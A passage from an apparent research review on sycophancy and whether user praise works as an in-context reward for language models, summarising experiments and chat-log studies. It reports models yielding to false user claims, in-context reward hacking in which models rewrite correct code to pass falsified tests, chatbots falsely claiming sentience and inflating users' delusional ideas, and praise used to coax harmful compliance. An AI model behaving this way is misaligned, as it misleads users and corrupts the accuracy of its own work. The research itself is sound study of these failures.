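| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Seeing its earlier answer seems to have helped Grok 4.2 considerably, while the drop in Mistral Small 4 is small enough to be due to chance. In the second turn, signs of yielding in the models' reasoning rose from 63.6% to 71.1% on yes-or-no questions about tissue samples but became less common on the other three question sets. A model that doubts its answer to a yes-or-no question can only switch to the user's answer, which may explain part of the rise.

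Differences in wording can also distort comparisons between single questions and follow-ups. In SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, models were more sycophantic when answering single questions than follow-ups, the reverse of what Ping and colleagues found. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) shows that SycEval's simplest single question names a wrong answer, while its simplest follow-up says only that the model is wrong. Tran's quiz results suggest that naming an answer can have a large effect by itself.

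### What models respond to in a user's message

If models respond to a user's stance, approval might affect them as well as objections. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) challenged one model's answer with a right or wrong answer from another. The challenged model accepted the other answer more often when a user gave it in a follow-up than when the model was asked to judge both answers side by side. Casual messages such as "The answer should be C" also had more influence than formal critiques, but the formal versions told the model to consider its earlier analysis, so tone may not be the only cause.

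Pressing a model with an unsupported claim can work better than offering evidence. Islam and colleagues found that stating the wrong answer was the most effective form of pressure on average, ahead of claiming authority or social consensus. In the medical experiment by Ping and colleagues, 8.69% of follow-ups succeeded when the user gave no evidence, compared with 5.67% when the user cited several invented sources. The models' reasoning included more checking of invented evidence in follow-ups than in single questions. A compliment gives the model even less to check, but it also doesn't suggest a new answer.

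The user's claimed role also mattered. In the follow-up conversations, the models gave in to users who said they were physicians 9.0% of the time, medical students 8.2%, nurses 5.8% and laypeople 5.1%. If the models had responded only to a user's likely expertise, practising nurses would probably have had more influence than students. Praise from someone with an impressive title might therefore have more effect than the person's knowledge justifies, but the experiment tested only false claims, not praise.

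Repeated pressure is often weaker when the user doesn't propose a different answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), objections without content changed 10.7% of Mistral 7B's answers and 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's, less than any kind of stated opinion did. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which changed 38.6% of its answers after such objections and 32.8% after a single stated opinion. Stating the wrong opinion over several rounds raised the rate in all three models. This is a reason to expect a larger effect from a user who keeps repeating the praised claim than from one who keeps saying "great".

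Emotional messages may be an exception. In SPINE, the model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of flawed logical arguments and 21.6% of plain objections. The simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. It was also appealing to the model to accept something false, so the result is poor evidence of how warmth towards a correct answer affects a model.

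### When the user doesn't object

Praise is missing from the test messages in this research. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), for example, uses six types of challenge at three strengths, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false."

Spiral-Bench is one of the few tests with a friendly user. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, another model plays a trusting, easily influenced person in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracy theories. GPT-5 and o3 each scored over 86 points for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) used the same setting and had models state what they assumed about the user. In every model tested, assumptions that the user wanted emotional support and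 company increased steadily over the conversation.

This fits the idea that models gradually infer what an approving user wants to hear. But the simulated user also brings up strange beliefs and personal troubles, which could lead models to the same inferences without any approval. A test of praise would need to compare this user with a less approving one who brings up the same beliefs and troubles.

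*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o. The results differed substantially in the developer interface, which nearly all automated tests use, so benchmark scores may not carry over to the product people use. Length may matter with real conversation histories too, since Stanford researchers found more delusional behaviour in GPT-5.4 when its context included more of the history.

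The benchmark *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) includes scenarios in which new evidence appears and the model should revise its position. None of the eight models failed to do so in any run. This is encouraging because it suggests that current models respond to good evidence during a friendly conversation. However, the user in these scenarios did not first praise the model's earlier position, and a user who is pleased with an answer may never supply such evidence.

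### Acknowledging a person or endorsing a claim

FIGS also separates sycophancy from appropriate warmth. A model can acknowledge that a colleague's missed deadline was frustrating without agreeing that the colleague missed it on purpose. The benchmark contains 500 scenarios, each with five user messages and five replies. Another model gives each conversation one score for yielding and another for responding to what the person shared.

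With an ordinary prompt, failure rates in the sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These rates are for deliberately difficult cases, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed. They report that 94% of the failures came after the first of the five replies. An even spread would put 80% there, and the simulated user applies more pressure as the conversation goes on.

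Telling the models to put accuracy first lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures to 7.4%, but its failures to acknowledge the person rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, lowered sycophancy failures to 24.9% without raising failures of acknowledgement above their original level. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

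A model can likewise answer a compliment warmly without endorsing the praised claim, so the rest of its reply may be more informative than the friendly opening. Kim and colleagues saw phrases such as "You raise a valid point" in every model they tested. Gemini models tended to continue with "Yes, but" and keep their position, while Claude models tended to continue with "Yes, and" and often gave theirs up. The researchers inferred this pattern from reading replies and did not measure it, so it remains a hypothesis. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that typically fewer than half of the replies that challenged an error explicitly refuted it. When a reply mixed affirmation with correction, most models were more likely to put the affirmation first if the user was seeking information than if the user was asking for a fact check.

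### Praise with a false claim attached

A user might write, "Your silting explanation is convincing, and since both ports were on the same river, the second one must have silted up too," when the ports were on different rivers. The user praises the model's explanation and adds a false claim, and the praise could make the model less likely to check that claim.

None of these experiments tests this case, and SPINE excludes it because its simulated user is not allowed to feign agreement. The closest evidence comes from questions that contain a false assumption. In SYCON Bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had an average Turn of Flip of 2.92 out of 5 on such questions. Even without any praise, both models often let the false assumption stand before the conversation ended.

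The usual measures would also miss the error. A model that accepted the false addition would still hold its original silting explanation, so its Turn of Flip would be 5. Even a measure designed to detect the false addition might fail if the model accepted the claim without stating it. One reply in SPINE advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, but the judge did not record a collapse because the reply never asserted the stereotype. Similarly, a model in the port example might suggest a museum display about two silted harbours without saying that the second one silted up.

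An experimenter could add the same false claim after a compliment in some conversations and after "OK" in others, then score both what the model says about the second port and what it helps the user do. Some conversations should add a true claim instead, to identify models that object to everything.

### Views that shift without approval

Even a full transcript of a long, friendly conversation may not show what changed the model's view. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked again. In some tasks, another model debated them or tried to persuade them on moral dilemmas and safety questions. In others, the models read or researched political material. The researchers measured the percentage of stated views that changed.

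| Model | After debate | After persuasion | After reading | After research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The researchers tested persuasion and reading on different questions, so the columns can't be cleanly compared. They also chose safety questions on which the models disagreed, which left room for views to move. The percentages aren't adjusted for how often a model would change its answer if simply asked twice. For GPT-5, such ordinary variation could easily explain the 1.7% after research, but the 72.7% after persuasion is far too large for that.

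Most of the change in stated views came early in the persuasion, while the choices models made when using software tools continued to shift over ten rounds. Reading more text tended to produce larger shifts on conservative topics, while shifts on progressive topics usually appeared early, if at all. The effect of length therefore varies, and a test that measures only the model's stated opinion could miss a later change in what it does.

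These shifts happened without anyone approving of an answer. In a long conversation about the port, every reply that develops the silting explanation adds arguments for it to the context, whether or not the user calls them convincing.

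## Does praise work as a reward inside the conversation?

If praise acts as a reward, users are unintentionally training the model for the length of the conversation. Researchers have tested a similar idea by placing marks or scores beside a model's earlier attempts. In some experiments, the marks made a large difference. In others, the model did almost as well when the researchers reversed the marks.

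### What a reward has to do

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that it earns more. Its tendency to choose each action is its policy, written π. For a language model, an action can be a whole answer, and the policy depends on the weights, written θ. REINFORCE, a classic training method, changes the weights after N answers to a question x:

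change in θ = (η ÷ N) × Σ (rᵢ − b) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here yᵢ is one of the answers, rᵢ is its reward, b is usually the average reward, and η sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction of weight change that would make that answer more likely. Answers therefore become more likely if their rewards are above average and less likely if they are below. Swapping the high and low rewards reverses every change.

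Text in the context would act as a reward if, with the weights fixed, it made approved behaviour more frequent and disapproved behaviour rarer, and if swapping which behaviour was approved and which was disapproved reversed both effects. The swap is the most demanding test, since a model may repeat an answer simply because it appears in the context.

In-context reinforcement learning is improvement from a model's own attempts and the rewards shown beside them, with the weights unchanged. The basic procedure is a loop:

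1. The model attempts a task.
2. A person, a program or another model gives the attempt a reward.
3. Software adds the attempt and its reward to the context as text.
4. The model reads the enlarged context and attempts the same task again, or a new one.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the context before attempt t as

C(t) = φ(τ₁, r₁), φ(τ₂, r₂), …, φ(τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

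where τ is an attempt, r is its reward, and φ is the template that turns the pair into text. The model then draws its next attempt from π(· | q, C(t)), where q is the task. Only C(t) changes from one attempt to the next.

An ordinary chat has roughly this form. In the port example, τ₁ is the explanation of silting, r₁ is the compliment, and q is the question about the second port. But users praise irregularly, rarely give a numerical score, and don't tell the model to seek more praise.

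### Learning from answers marked right or wrong

The strongest evidence that marking a model's answers right or wrong matters comes from Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. Their main task used Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, such as "declined transfer". The prompt didn't list the categories, so the model had to guess them. Software compared each guess with an answer key and began the next user message with the verdict, followed by the next customer's question. A right guess got a verdict such as "'declined transfer' is the correct answer! Good job!" and a wrong one got "You can do better!"

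This is close to a user praising one answer and then asking about something else, but the model also had an instruction to use the feedback to make better predictions. Most users don't give that instruction.

After 10,000 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 separate test questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. For comparison, it reached 86.2% with its context filled with correct examples from the answer key.

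However, the result depended heavily on the software, which discarded every wrong guess and put a random 10% of the right ones into the context for each new question. When the software kept all the guesses, as an ordinary chat does, Qwen reached only 17.4%. The successful method also needed many examples. Qwen got 5,726 of the 10,000 questions right, so by the end it was reading about 570 approved answers at a time.

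To find out how much the marks contributed, the researchers changed them. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's final accuracy on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar collection with 150 categories. For every row, the software included a random 10% of the eligible attempts.

| Attempts eligible for the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Right attempts only, marked right | 66.0% | 81.4% |
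| All attempts, with true marks | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All attempts, with 10% of the marks reversed | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All attempts, without marks | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All attempts, with every mark reversed | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Wrong attempts only, marked wrong | 21.4% | 20.8% |

Without marks, or with reversed marks, the gains in these figures shrank but did not disappear, though Monea and colleagues describe them as negligible. True marks added 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150 compared with the same method without marks, so the model was using the marks. Removing the wrong attempts added another 20 to 23 points, more than the marks did.

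Reversing the marks meant telling the model "Good job!" after its wrong answers and criticising its right ones. If the marks had worked as a reward, accuracy should have fallen well below the level without marks. It was 2.6 points lower on Banking77 and 6 points higher on CLINC150. Accurate approval helped the model, but consistently approving its errors did little extra harm.

The marks mattered most when the model had no other way to find the answer. In another version, the researchers replaced the category names with meaningless labels such as "label5". Llama's accuracy on Banking77 still rose from 2.0% to 45.4% when the context kept only right guesses. Without marks, accuracy with these labels did not improve. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B's accuracy rose only from 1.4% to 17.4% with the same method.

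None of these comparisons isolates the effect of praise. The message after a right guess repeated the category name, said it was correct, and added "Good job!" Earlier experiments suggest that the category name may have had the largest effect. Removing only "Good job!" would show whether the praise had any additional effect.

### Improving from scores alone

A model can also improve when the feedback is only a number. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini et al., 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The same model, prompted separately, scored each step of an attempt as 0, 1 or 3, depending on whether 24 still seemed reachable. The prompt for the next attempt contained all the earlier attempts and scores, along with an instruction either to try something completely different or to aim for a higher reward.

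With alternating instructions, the model solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts. It solved 49% when it made 50 independent attempts, and 47% when it wrote criticism of its own answers instead of receiving scores. The method also did better than the alternatives in two other tasks:

| Task | With scored attempts | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24, GPT-4.1 | 90% solved | 49% with independent attempts |
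| ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini | 88 points out of 100 | 83 with self-criticism |
| Creative writing, GPT-4.1 | Preferred in 93.8% of comparisons | Best of 50 independent attempts |

ScienceWorld is a text game in which the player does simple science experiments. For creative writing, another model chose between stories written using the two methods.

Song and colleagues tested whether the model improved at the Game of 24 partly because it could see its earlier attempts and avoid them. When they asked for different answers without giving scores, the results were significantly worse. Performance also fell when they removed the reward. The versions that did best all combined real scores with an instruction to use them, whereas a compliment in an ordinary chat comes without that instruction.

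Another experiment tested whether scores could give the model information it did not have. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and tried to reproduce their abstracts. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the attempt. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 on average, and self-criticism reached 0.45. With scored attempts in the context, the model reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. The score does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts may explain some of the improvement, but the model could not have found the missing wording by judging its own attempts.

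The researchers also tested how scores affect processing inside Qwen3-32B. They randomly gave each earlier story a score of 1 or 10, so that the score could not reflect the story's quality, and measured the model's attention heads, the components that control how much it draws on each part of the context. Of 2,048 heads, 597 responded to the score, about six times as many as expected by chance, which shows that the model was processing the scores. Of those 597 heads, 348 drew more on low-scored stories and 249 drew more on high-scored ones, so a high score doesn't simply make the model pay more attention to an answer.

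### Reversing the rewards

Kwon and colleagues carried out the swap while the model repeatedly attempted the same problem. Qwen3.5-9B worked on 40 tasks from each of three collections, two of programming problems and one from ScienceWorld. After each programming attempt, the context showed the share of tests the program had passed. In ScienceWorld, it showed the total points.

The researchers compared true rewards with random rewards, no rewards, and reversed rewards, calculated as

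reversed reward = highest possible reward − true reward + lowest possible reward

The model did better with earlier attempts in the context than without them, whatever rewards those attempts were given. Reversing the rewards lowered scores slightly on the programming problems, but the model still improved. The improvement in ScienceWorld is striking because the prompt included an instruction to imitate attempts with higher returns, which would have meant imitating the worst attempts when the rewards were reversed.

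On MBPP+, one set of programming problems, the final score was 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty range was from a loss of 0.042 to a gain of 0.098. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one as large as Monea and colleagues found.

In a second experiment, six models saw the same five attempts at each programming problem, with only the rewards changed. The researchers called an improvement reward-sensitive if the model did better with true rewards than with either random or reversed ones. Only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem met that standard. Another 133 improved without meeting it, and 213 did not improve.

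Those figures may make rewards look less important than they are. If a model solved a problem equally well with true and reversed rewards, the tie counted as evidence that rewards didn't matter, even if the problem was too easy to show a difference. Rewards also mattered more in the first experiment, where the model added its new attempts to the context and about half of the improvement on MBPP+ depended on the rewards.

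### How much showing an answer makes the model repeat it

Kwon and colleagues also separated the effect of seeing an attempt from the effect of its reward. They calculated how likely the model was to write a particular program, first with that program in the context and then with it removed:

ΔLOO = log π(attempt | task, instructions, all attempts) − log π(attempt | task, instructions, all other attempts)

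LOO stands for "leave one out". The researchers averaged the log-probabilities over the pieces of text in the program so that its length would not dominate the result. A value of 0 means showing the attempt made no difference. A value of 0.416 means each piece of text became about 1.5 times as likely on average (e^0.416 ≈ 1.52).

They applied this measure to the best and worst of ten attempts at each programming problem. They also had the model write 500 new programs in each condition and counted how often it reproduced those two attempts.

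| Condition | Worst attempt: ΔLOO | Worst attempt: repeated | Best attempt: ΔLOO | Best attempt: repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attempts shown | | 0.7% | | 1.1% |
| Attempts shown, no rewards | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
| This attempt's reward reversed | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

As expected, a low reward made the worst attempt less likely, and a false high reward made it more likely. But the largest change from adding a reward was 0.058, about 14% of the 0.416 change from showing the model the attempt. Even when shown with its true low reward, the worst attempt appeared more than three times as often as when the model had not seen it.

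The 14% figure compares a reward with no reward, which is closer to the difference between praise and silence. A better guide to the difference between criticism and praise is the effect of switching the worst attempt from its true reward to a false high one. This changed ΔLOO by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing that attempt.

Position mattered much more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context raised its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, although an appendix gives the second figure as 14.9%. Adding five more copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. Moving the worst attempt to the end raised its rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%.

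The model might copy a recent attempt more often because it recognises good code or because the attempt has a high reward, and that contrast doesn't show which. To find out, the researchers needed to put the best attempt last and reverse its reward, which they did not do. This combination matters most for conversations because praise usually follows the latest answer.

Worded rewards may also have more effect than numbers. In a smaller ScienceWorld test, the researchers replaced the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Reversing these words clearly hurt performance, whereas reversing the numbers had not. In the programming test, words did not noticeably increase the effect of rewards, so the result may depend on the task. Even so, it makes the numerical experiments weaker evidence of how a model responds when a user writes "that was convincing".

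### Evidence that scores and probabilities move together

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion using a similar measurement. The researchers gave models eight scored attempts and measured how much this changed each attempt's log-probability. In tasks based on mathematics and reading comprehension, attempts with higher scores tended to gain more. The rank correlation between score and gain, where 1 would be a perfect match, ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 across five models and was highest in the largest model.

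They also proved that the basic mechanism of these models could perform a calculation resembling REINFORCE. With suitable weights, it could combine earlier answers in proportion to their rewards:

new internal state = old internal state + (η ÷ N) × Σ rᵢyᵢ

This shows that an attention mechanism can do the calculation in a simplified setting. Kaneko and Baldwin don't claim that real models use exactly those weights.

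The correlations contradict Kwon's result less directly than they seem to. A correlation shows whether high scores go with large increases, but not how much of the increase the scores caused. Kaneko and Baldwin also listed the attempts from lowest to highest score. The best one therefore always came last, the position where Kwon and colleagues found that a good attempt had the most influence.

As a check, Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores, and the correlation fell almost to zero. They take this as evidence that the scores caused the changes. That conclusion holds if they compared the changes with the original scores. If they used the shuffled scores that the model saw, a correlation near zero would mean the opposite, because a model that responded to its scores would have responded to the shuffled ones too.

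### Why the experiments might disagree

No experiment has tested these explanations directly, so what follows is inference.

Rewards may matter mainly when they give the model information it can't work out for itself. The model can't tell by reasoning which bank questions belong to "label5". The marks supply that information, and without them Llama learned nothing. With a programming problem, however, the model can read an earlier program and often tell whether it works, so it can ignore a false score that conflicts with the code and still use the code. The experiment with unseen abstracts also fits this explanation.

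The Game of 24 fits less well, since the scores came from the same model that was playing. Perhaps they helped because judging one step is easier than planning a whole solution, so the scores added judgements the model had not made while playing. If so, a reward can be useful when it supplies a judgement the model could have made but didn't.

It may also matter how precisely the feedback identifies what was good. Both teams used ScienceWorld, but Song and colleagues showed the model which steps had earned points, while Kwon and colleagues showed it only the total for each attempt. The model can't learn which actions to repeat from a total, or from praise like "Great answer." But stories that received only one overall score also improved in Song's experiment, so detailed feedback can't be essential.

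Filtering explains some of the difference. Monea's best methods removed wrong attempts, leaving a set of correct examples that any model could learn from. The rewards mattered more because the software used them to select examples than because the model read them. When a user praises an answer, the answers they disliked stay in the conversation.

Model size is a less convincing explanation, because Monea and colleagues found large gains in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Kwon and colleagues found little sensitivity to rewards in GPT-5 mini. Neither team tested the largest current models.

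A direct test could combine the two designs. Researchers could give one model two kinds of task, one with arbitrary labels and one with programs it can check, and reverse the rewards in both. If the first explanation is right, the reversal should hurt performance much more on the task with arbitrary labels.

### What this means for a praised claim

Suppose the user calls the silting explanation convincing and then asks about the second port. Kwon's results suggest that the model may well mention silting again, mainly because its explanation is recent and visible, and slightly because of the compliment. This fits earlier evidence of choice-supportive bias, in which models became more confident in answers they could see they had given. A compliment that repeats the word "silting" might have a larger effect than one that says only "great", since extra copies of an attempt greatly increased repetition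 in Kwon's experiment.

After a single compliment, the model also has no criticized answer to compare with the praised one. If the user asked about ten ports, praised every explanation based on silting and criticized every explanation based on war, the model would have a pattern to use.

Whether the pattern helped or harmed would depend on what information the praise carried. If the user is sorting ports for a museum under a private scheme, with labels such as "type B", or choosing a style for the museum's signs, approval gives the model information it couldn't otherwise have. The user needs the model to learn from praise in these cases.

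A model can partly check a claim about why a port declined against the history it has learned, so approval should have less effect than it does with arbitrary labels. But the model may have little information about an obscure port. If praise has an effect because the model lacks information, it will have the most influence where the model is least able to detect that the user is wrong.

Such an effect might still not show that praise works as a reward. If the model treats the user as knowledgeable about the port, the compliment is evidence that its explanation was right. To tell these apart, an experimenter could praise ten silting explanations and then ask about the decline of a desert trading town, where silting makes no sense. Evidence about harbours should have little effect on that answer, but a reward for giving a single natural cause might still push the model towards drought or shifting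 sand. The experimenter would then swap the praise and criticism to see whether the answers reversed too.

### When a model follows flawed feedback

Accurate feedback can improve answers, but a model that depends on feedback may also follow it when it is wrong. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model does better by the standard of flawed feedback at the expense of the real goal, without any change in its weights. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 184 programming problems. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test, either genuine or altered, and could revise its program up to eight times.

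All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over the conversation. In one example, a model wrote a correct program, saw it fail an incorrect test, and changed it to pass. The new program failed most of the hidden tests that checked whether it worked.

Most models rarely cheated in obvious ways, such as writing the expected output directly into the program. More often, they changed the program to solve a different problem, one in which the false test would have been right. These cases made up 40% to 70% of most models' errors. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit a false test, then change it back when a genuine test appeared. Claude's errors more often built on each other.

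Many of these errors look like misplaced trust in the tests, although the term "reward hacking" suggests a model chasing a score. A failed test is normally good evidence that a program is wrong, and the model had no warning that some tests were false. Each false test also included an answer, which gave the model far more to follow than a compliment would.

Praise might cause a similar failure. If a user always compliments confident, single-cause explanations, the model might give more of them, even for ports that declined for several reasons. Its answers would please the user but become less accurate. Chen's results make this plausible, but they concern false criticism of correct programs. No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment with false approval of incorrect programs.

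Training can make the problem worse or better. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to improve its programs using feedback, and the number of reward-hacking errors rose from 229 to 855. When they added examples with false tests to the training, the number fell to 85. Over eight revisions, the accuracy of the model trained with these examples rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, while that of the model trained without them fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. However, the extra training made the model slightly worse on another set of problems where the feedback was accurate.

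### Training models to learn from feedback

Some developers want models to respond more to what users say, because current models often ignore useful corrections. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics problem on which Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer three times, although a teacher had explained the mistake. The model eventually repeated the answer without any visible reasoning.

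The Google DeepMind researchers turned ordinary problems into lessons. One copy of a model played the student, and another played the teacher, which could see the solution but had to give hints without revealing it. If the student reached the right answer, it received a reward and the lesson ended. If not, the teacher gave another hint. Training then changed the student's weights to make successful conversations more likely.

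After training on mathematics alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash also used hints better in other subjects. Its average score on visual puzzles, programming and linguistics rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Training it on the same kind of problem without the conversation left the average at 31.9%.

A companion study, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), applied a similar method to Gemma 3 12B. When a user revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece, the trained model solved 69.9% of the problems, up from 62.7%. A version that first practised asking questions was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification and made far fewer premature attempts.

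Neither method teaches a model how to respond to praise. The lesson ends as soon as the student gives the right answer, so the student never sees a message approving it. The teacher is also never mistaken about the solution, so trusting the teacher almost always helps during training. This prepares the student poorly for users who are confidently wrong. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether this kind of training could encourage sycophancy but don't test it.

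The remedy might be similar to Chen's. Some lessons could continue after a right answer is praised, and others after a wrong answer is praised. The student would be rewarded only for keeping the right answer and correcting the wrong one. Neither always trusting praise nor always sticking to its answer would earn the reward in every lesson, so the student would have to learn how far to trust praise.

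### Do users exploit a reward signal?

It is mostly wrong to describe friendly users as exploiting a reward signal in the model within a single conversation. The experiments show that models can process rewards and sometimes learn a great deal from them, but the clearest gains came from hundreds of selected examples or from prompts that told the model to seek higher scores, and a few compliments in a chat provide neither.

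"Exploit" is also a misleading word for what the user does. In reinforcement learning, the learner exploits by repeating whatever has earned the most reward so far instead of exploring alternatives. In reward hacking, the model exploits flawed feedback, and the person who gave that feedback often loses out. A user who praises a doubtful claim and gets more of it likewise gains nothing.

Some users praise models strategically, and Liu, Zhang and Choi found some doing so to coax models into harmful tasks. Such praise might work by making a refusal seem out of place, or by leaving a partly compliant answer in the context for the model to continue. Their logs aren't enough to determine whether the praise itself made a difference. Approval is better described as a reward when a company collects it from users and uses it to change a model's weights, because approved answers can then become more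 likely in later conversations.

Withholding praise would do little to avoid reinforcing a doubtful claim, because the claim would still be in the context. Removing the claim is more promising. When Kwon and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a short written reflection on what had gone wrong, the share of new programs that matched an earlier attempt fell from 30.5% to about 12%. That was below the 16.3% that matched by coincidence when the model had seen no earlier attempts.

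## What long real conversations show

Most experiments so far lasted only a few turns, and the researchers wrote the users' messages in advance or had another model write them. Logs of real use can cover months, and the users chose when to approve, argue or change the subject. Because researchers didn't control those choices, logs can't isolate the effect of a compliment. But they can show whether a claim tends to persist because the user keeps returning to it or because the chatbot does.

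### What 19 users and their chatbots wrote

The most detailed logs come from conversations that went badly. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of whom belonged to a support group for such users. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The median conversation had 14 messages, but some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months.

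The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash label each message for 28 features. In a sample that people also checked, its labels matched the majority human judgement 77.9% of the time. It labelled 15.5% of user messages as showing signs of delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbot messages as falsely presenting the chatbot as sentient.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way (the paper also gives a figure of more than 80%), and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". Chatbots often restated what the user had said, extended it, and called it unique and important. A doubtful idea could therefore grow considerably without any praise from the user.

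None of the 28 labels is for praise of an answer. The closest ones cover affection for the chatbot. One user thanked a chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for", and it replied that it was "proud to have walked this with you". The chatbot returned the user's warmth, but the compliment was about the relationship rather than any particular claim.

Affection sometimes preceded false claims too. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the usual level. The odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual level. The topic could explain much of this, since a chatbot has many more openings to claim feelings in a romantic conversation than in one about tax.

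### A model of four influences

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of 390,447 messages in 19 users' conversations with chatbots to estimate whose messages kept delusions going. A message counted as endorsing a delusion if it expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, but not if it was a joke, fiction or a hypothetical statement. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

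The model contains four influences:

- The user's messages affect the chatbot's later messages.
- The chatbot's messages affect the user's later messages.
- The user's messages affect the same user's later messages.
- The chatbot's messages affect the same chatbot's later messages.

A speaker's effect on their own later messages is called self-influence. It is a statistical effect, so it doesn't show what happens inside a person or a chatbot. For the chatbot's reply number t, the model combines self-influence with the user's influence:

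log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β(user) × z(user, t) + β(self) × z(self, t)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The constant α sets the starting level, each β sets the strength of an influence, and each z records how much of that influence has built up. The same rule updates every z:

z(t) = e^(−λ) × [z(t − 1) + u(t)]

For the chatbot's self-influence, u(t) is 1 if its previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 otherwise. For the user's influence, u(t) is the number of delusional messages the user has sent since the chatbot's previous reply. The constant λ controls how quickly the influence fades, with a half-life of ln 2 ÷ λ. If new delusional messages arrive before the influence of the old ones has faded, their effects add up. Every z returns to zero when a new conversation begins.

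### How long each influence lasted

The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, while the chatbot's influence on itself lasted much longer. In the table, a "turn" is a turn by the speaker being influenced, and the "average push" is how much an influence added to the log-odds of a delusional message, averaged over all the messages it could affect.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life | Average push | Messages where it raised the odds more than 7.4-fold |
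| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 turns | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 turns | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 turns | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 turns | 1.09 | 25.8% |

The user's influence starts at a strength of 5.68 but has faded considerably by the chatbot's first reply. According to the equations, one delusional message from the user adds about 1.25 to the log-odds that this reply is delusional, 0.28 for the next reply and 0.06 for the one after. One delusional message from the chatbot adds 0.95 to the log-odds for its own next reply and still adds 0.32 five replies later. Summed over all later replies, the chatbot's message adds about 4.0 and the user's about 1.6.

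The chatbots also endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did. This higher frequency and the longer-lasting effect explain why the chatbots' average influence on themselves was more than four times the users' influence on them.

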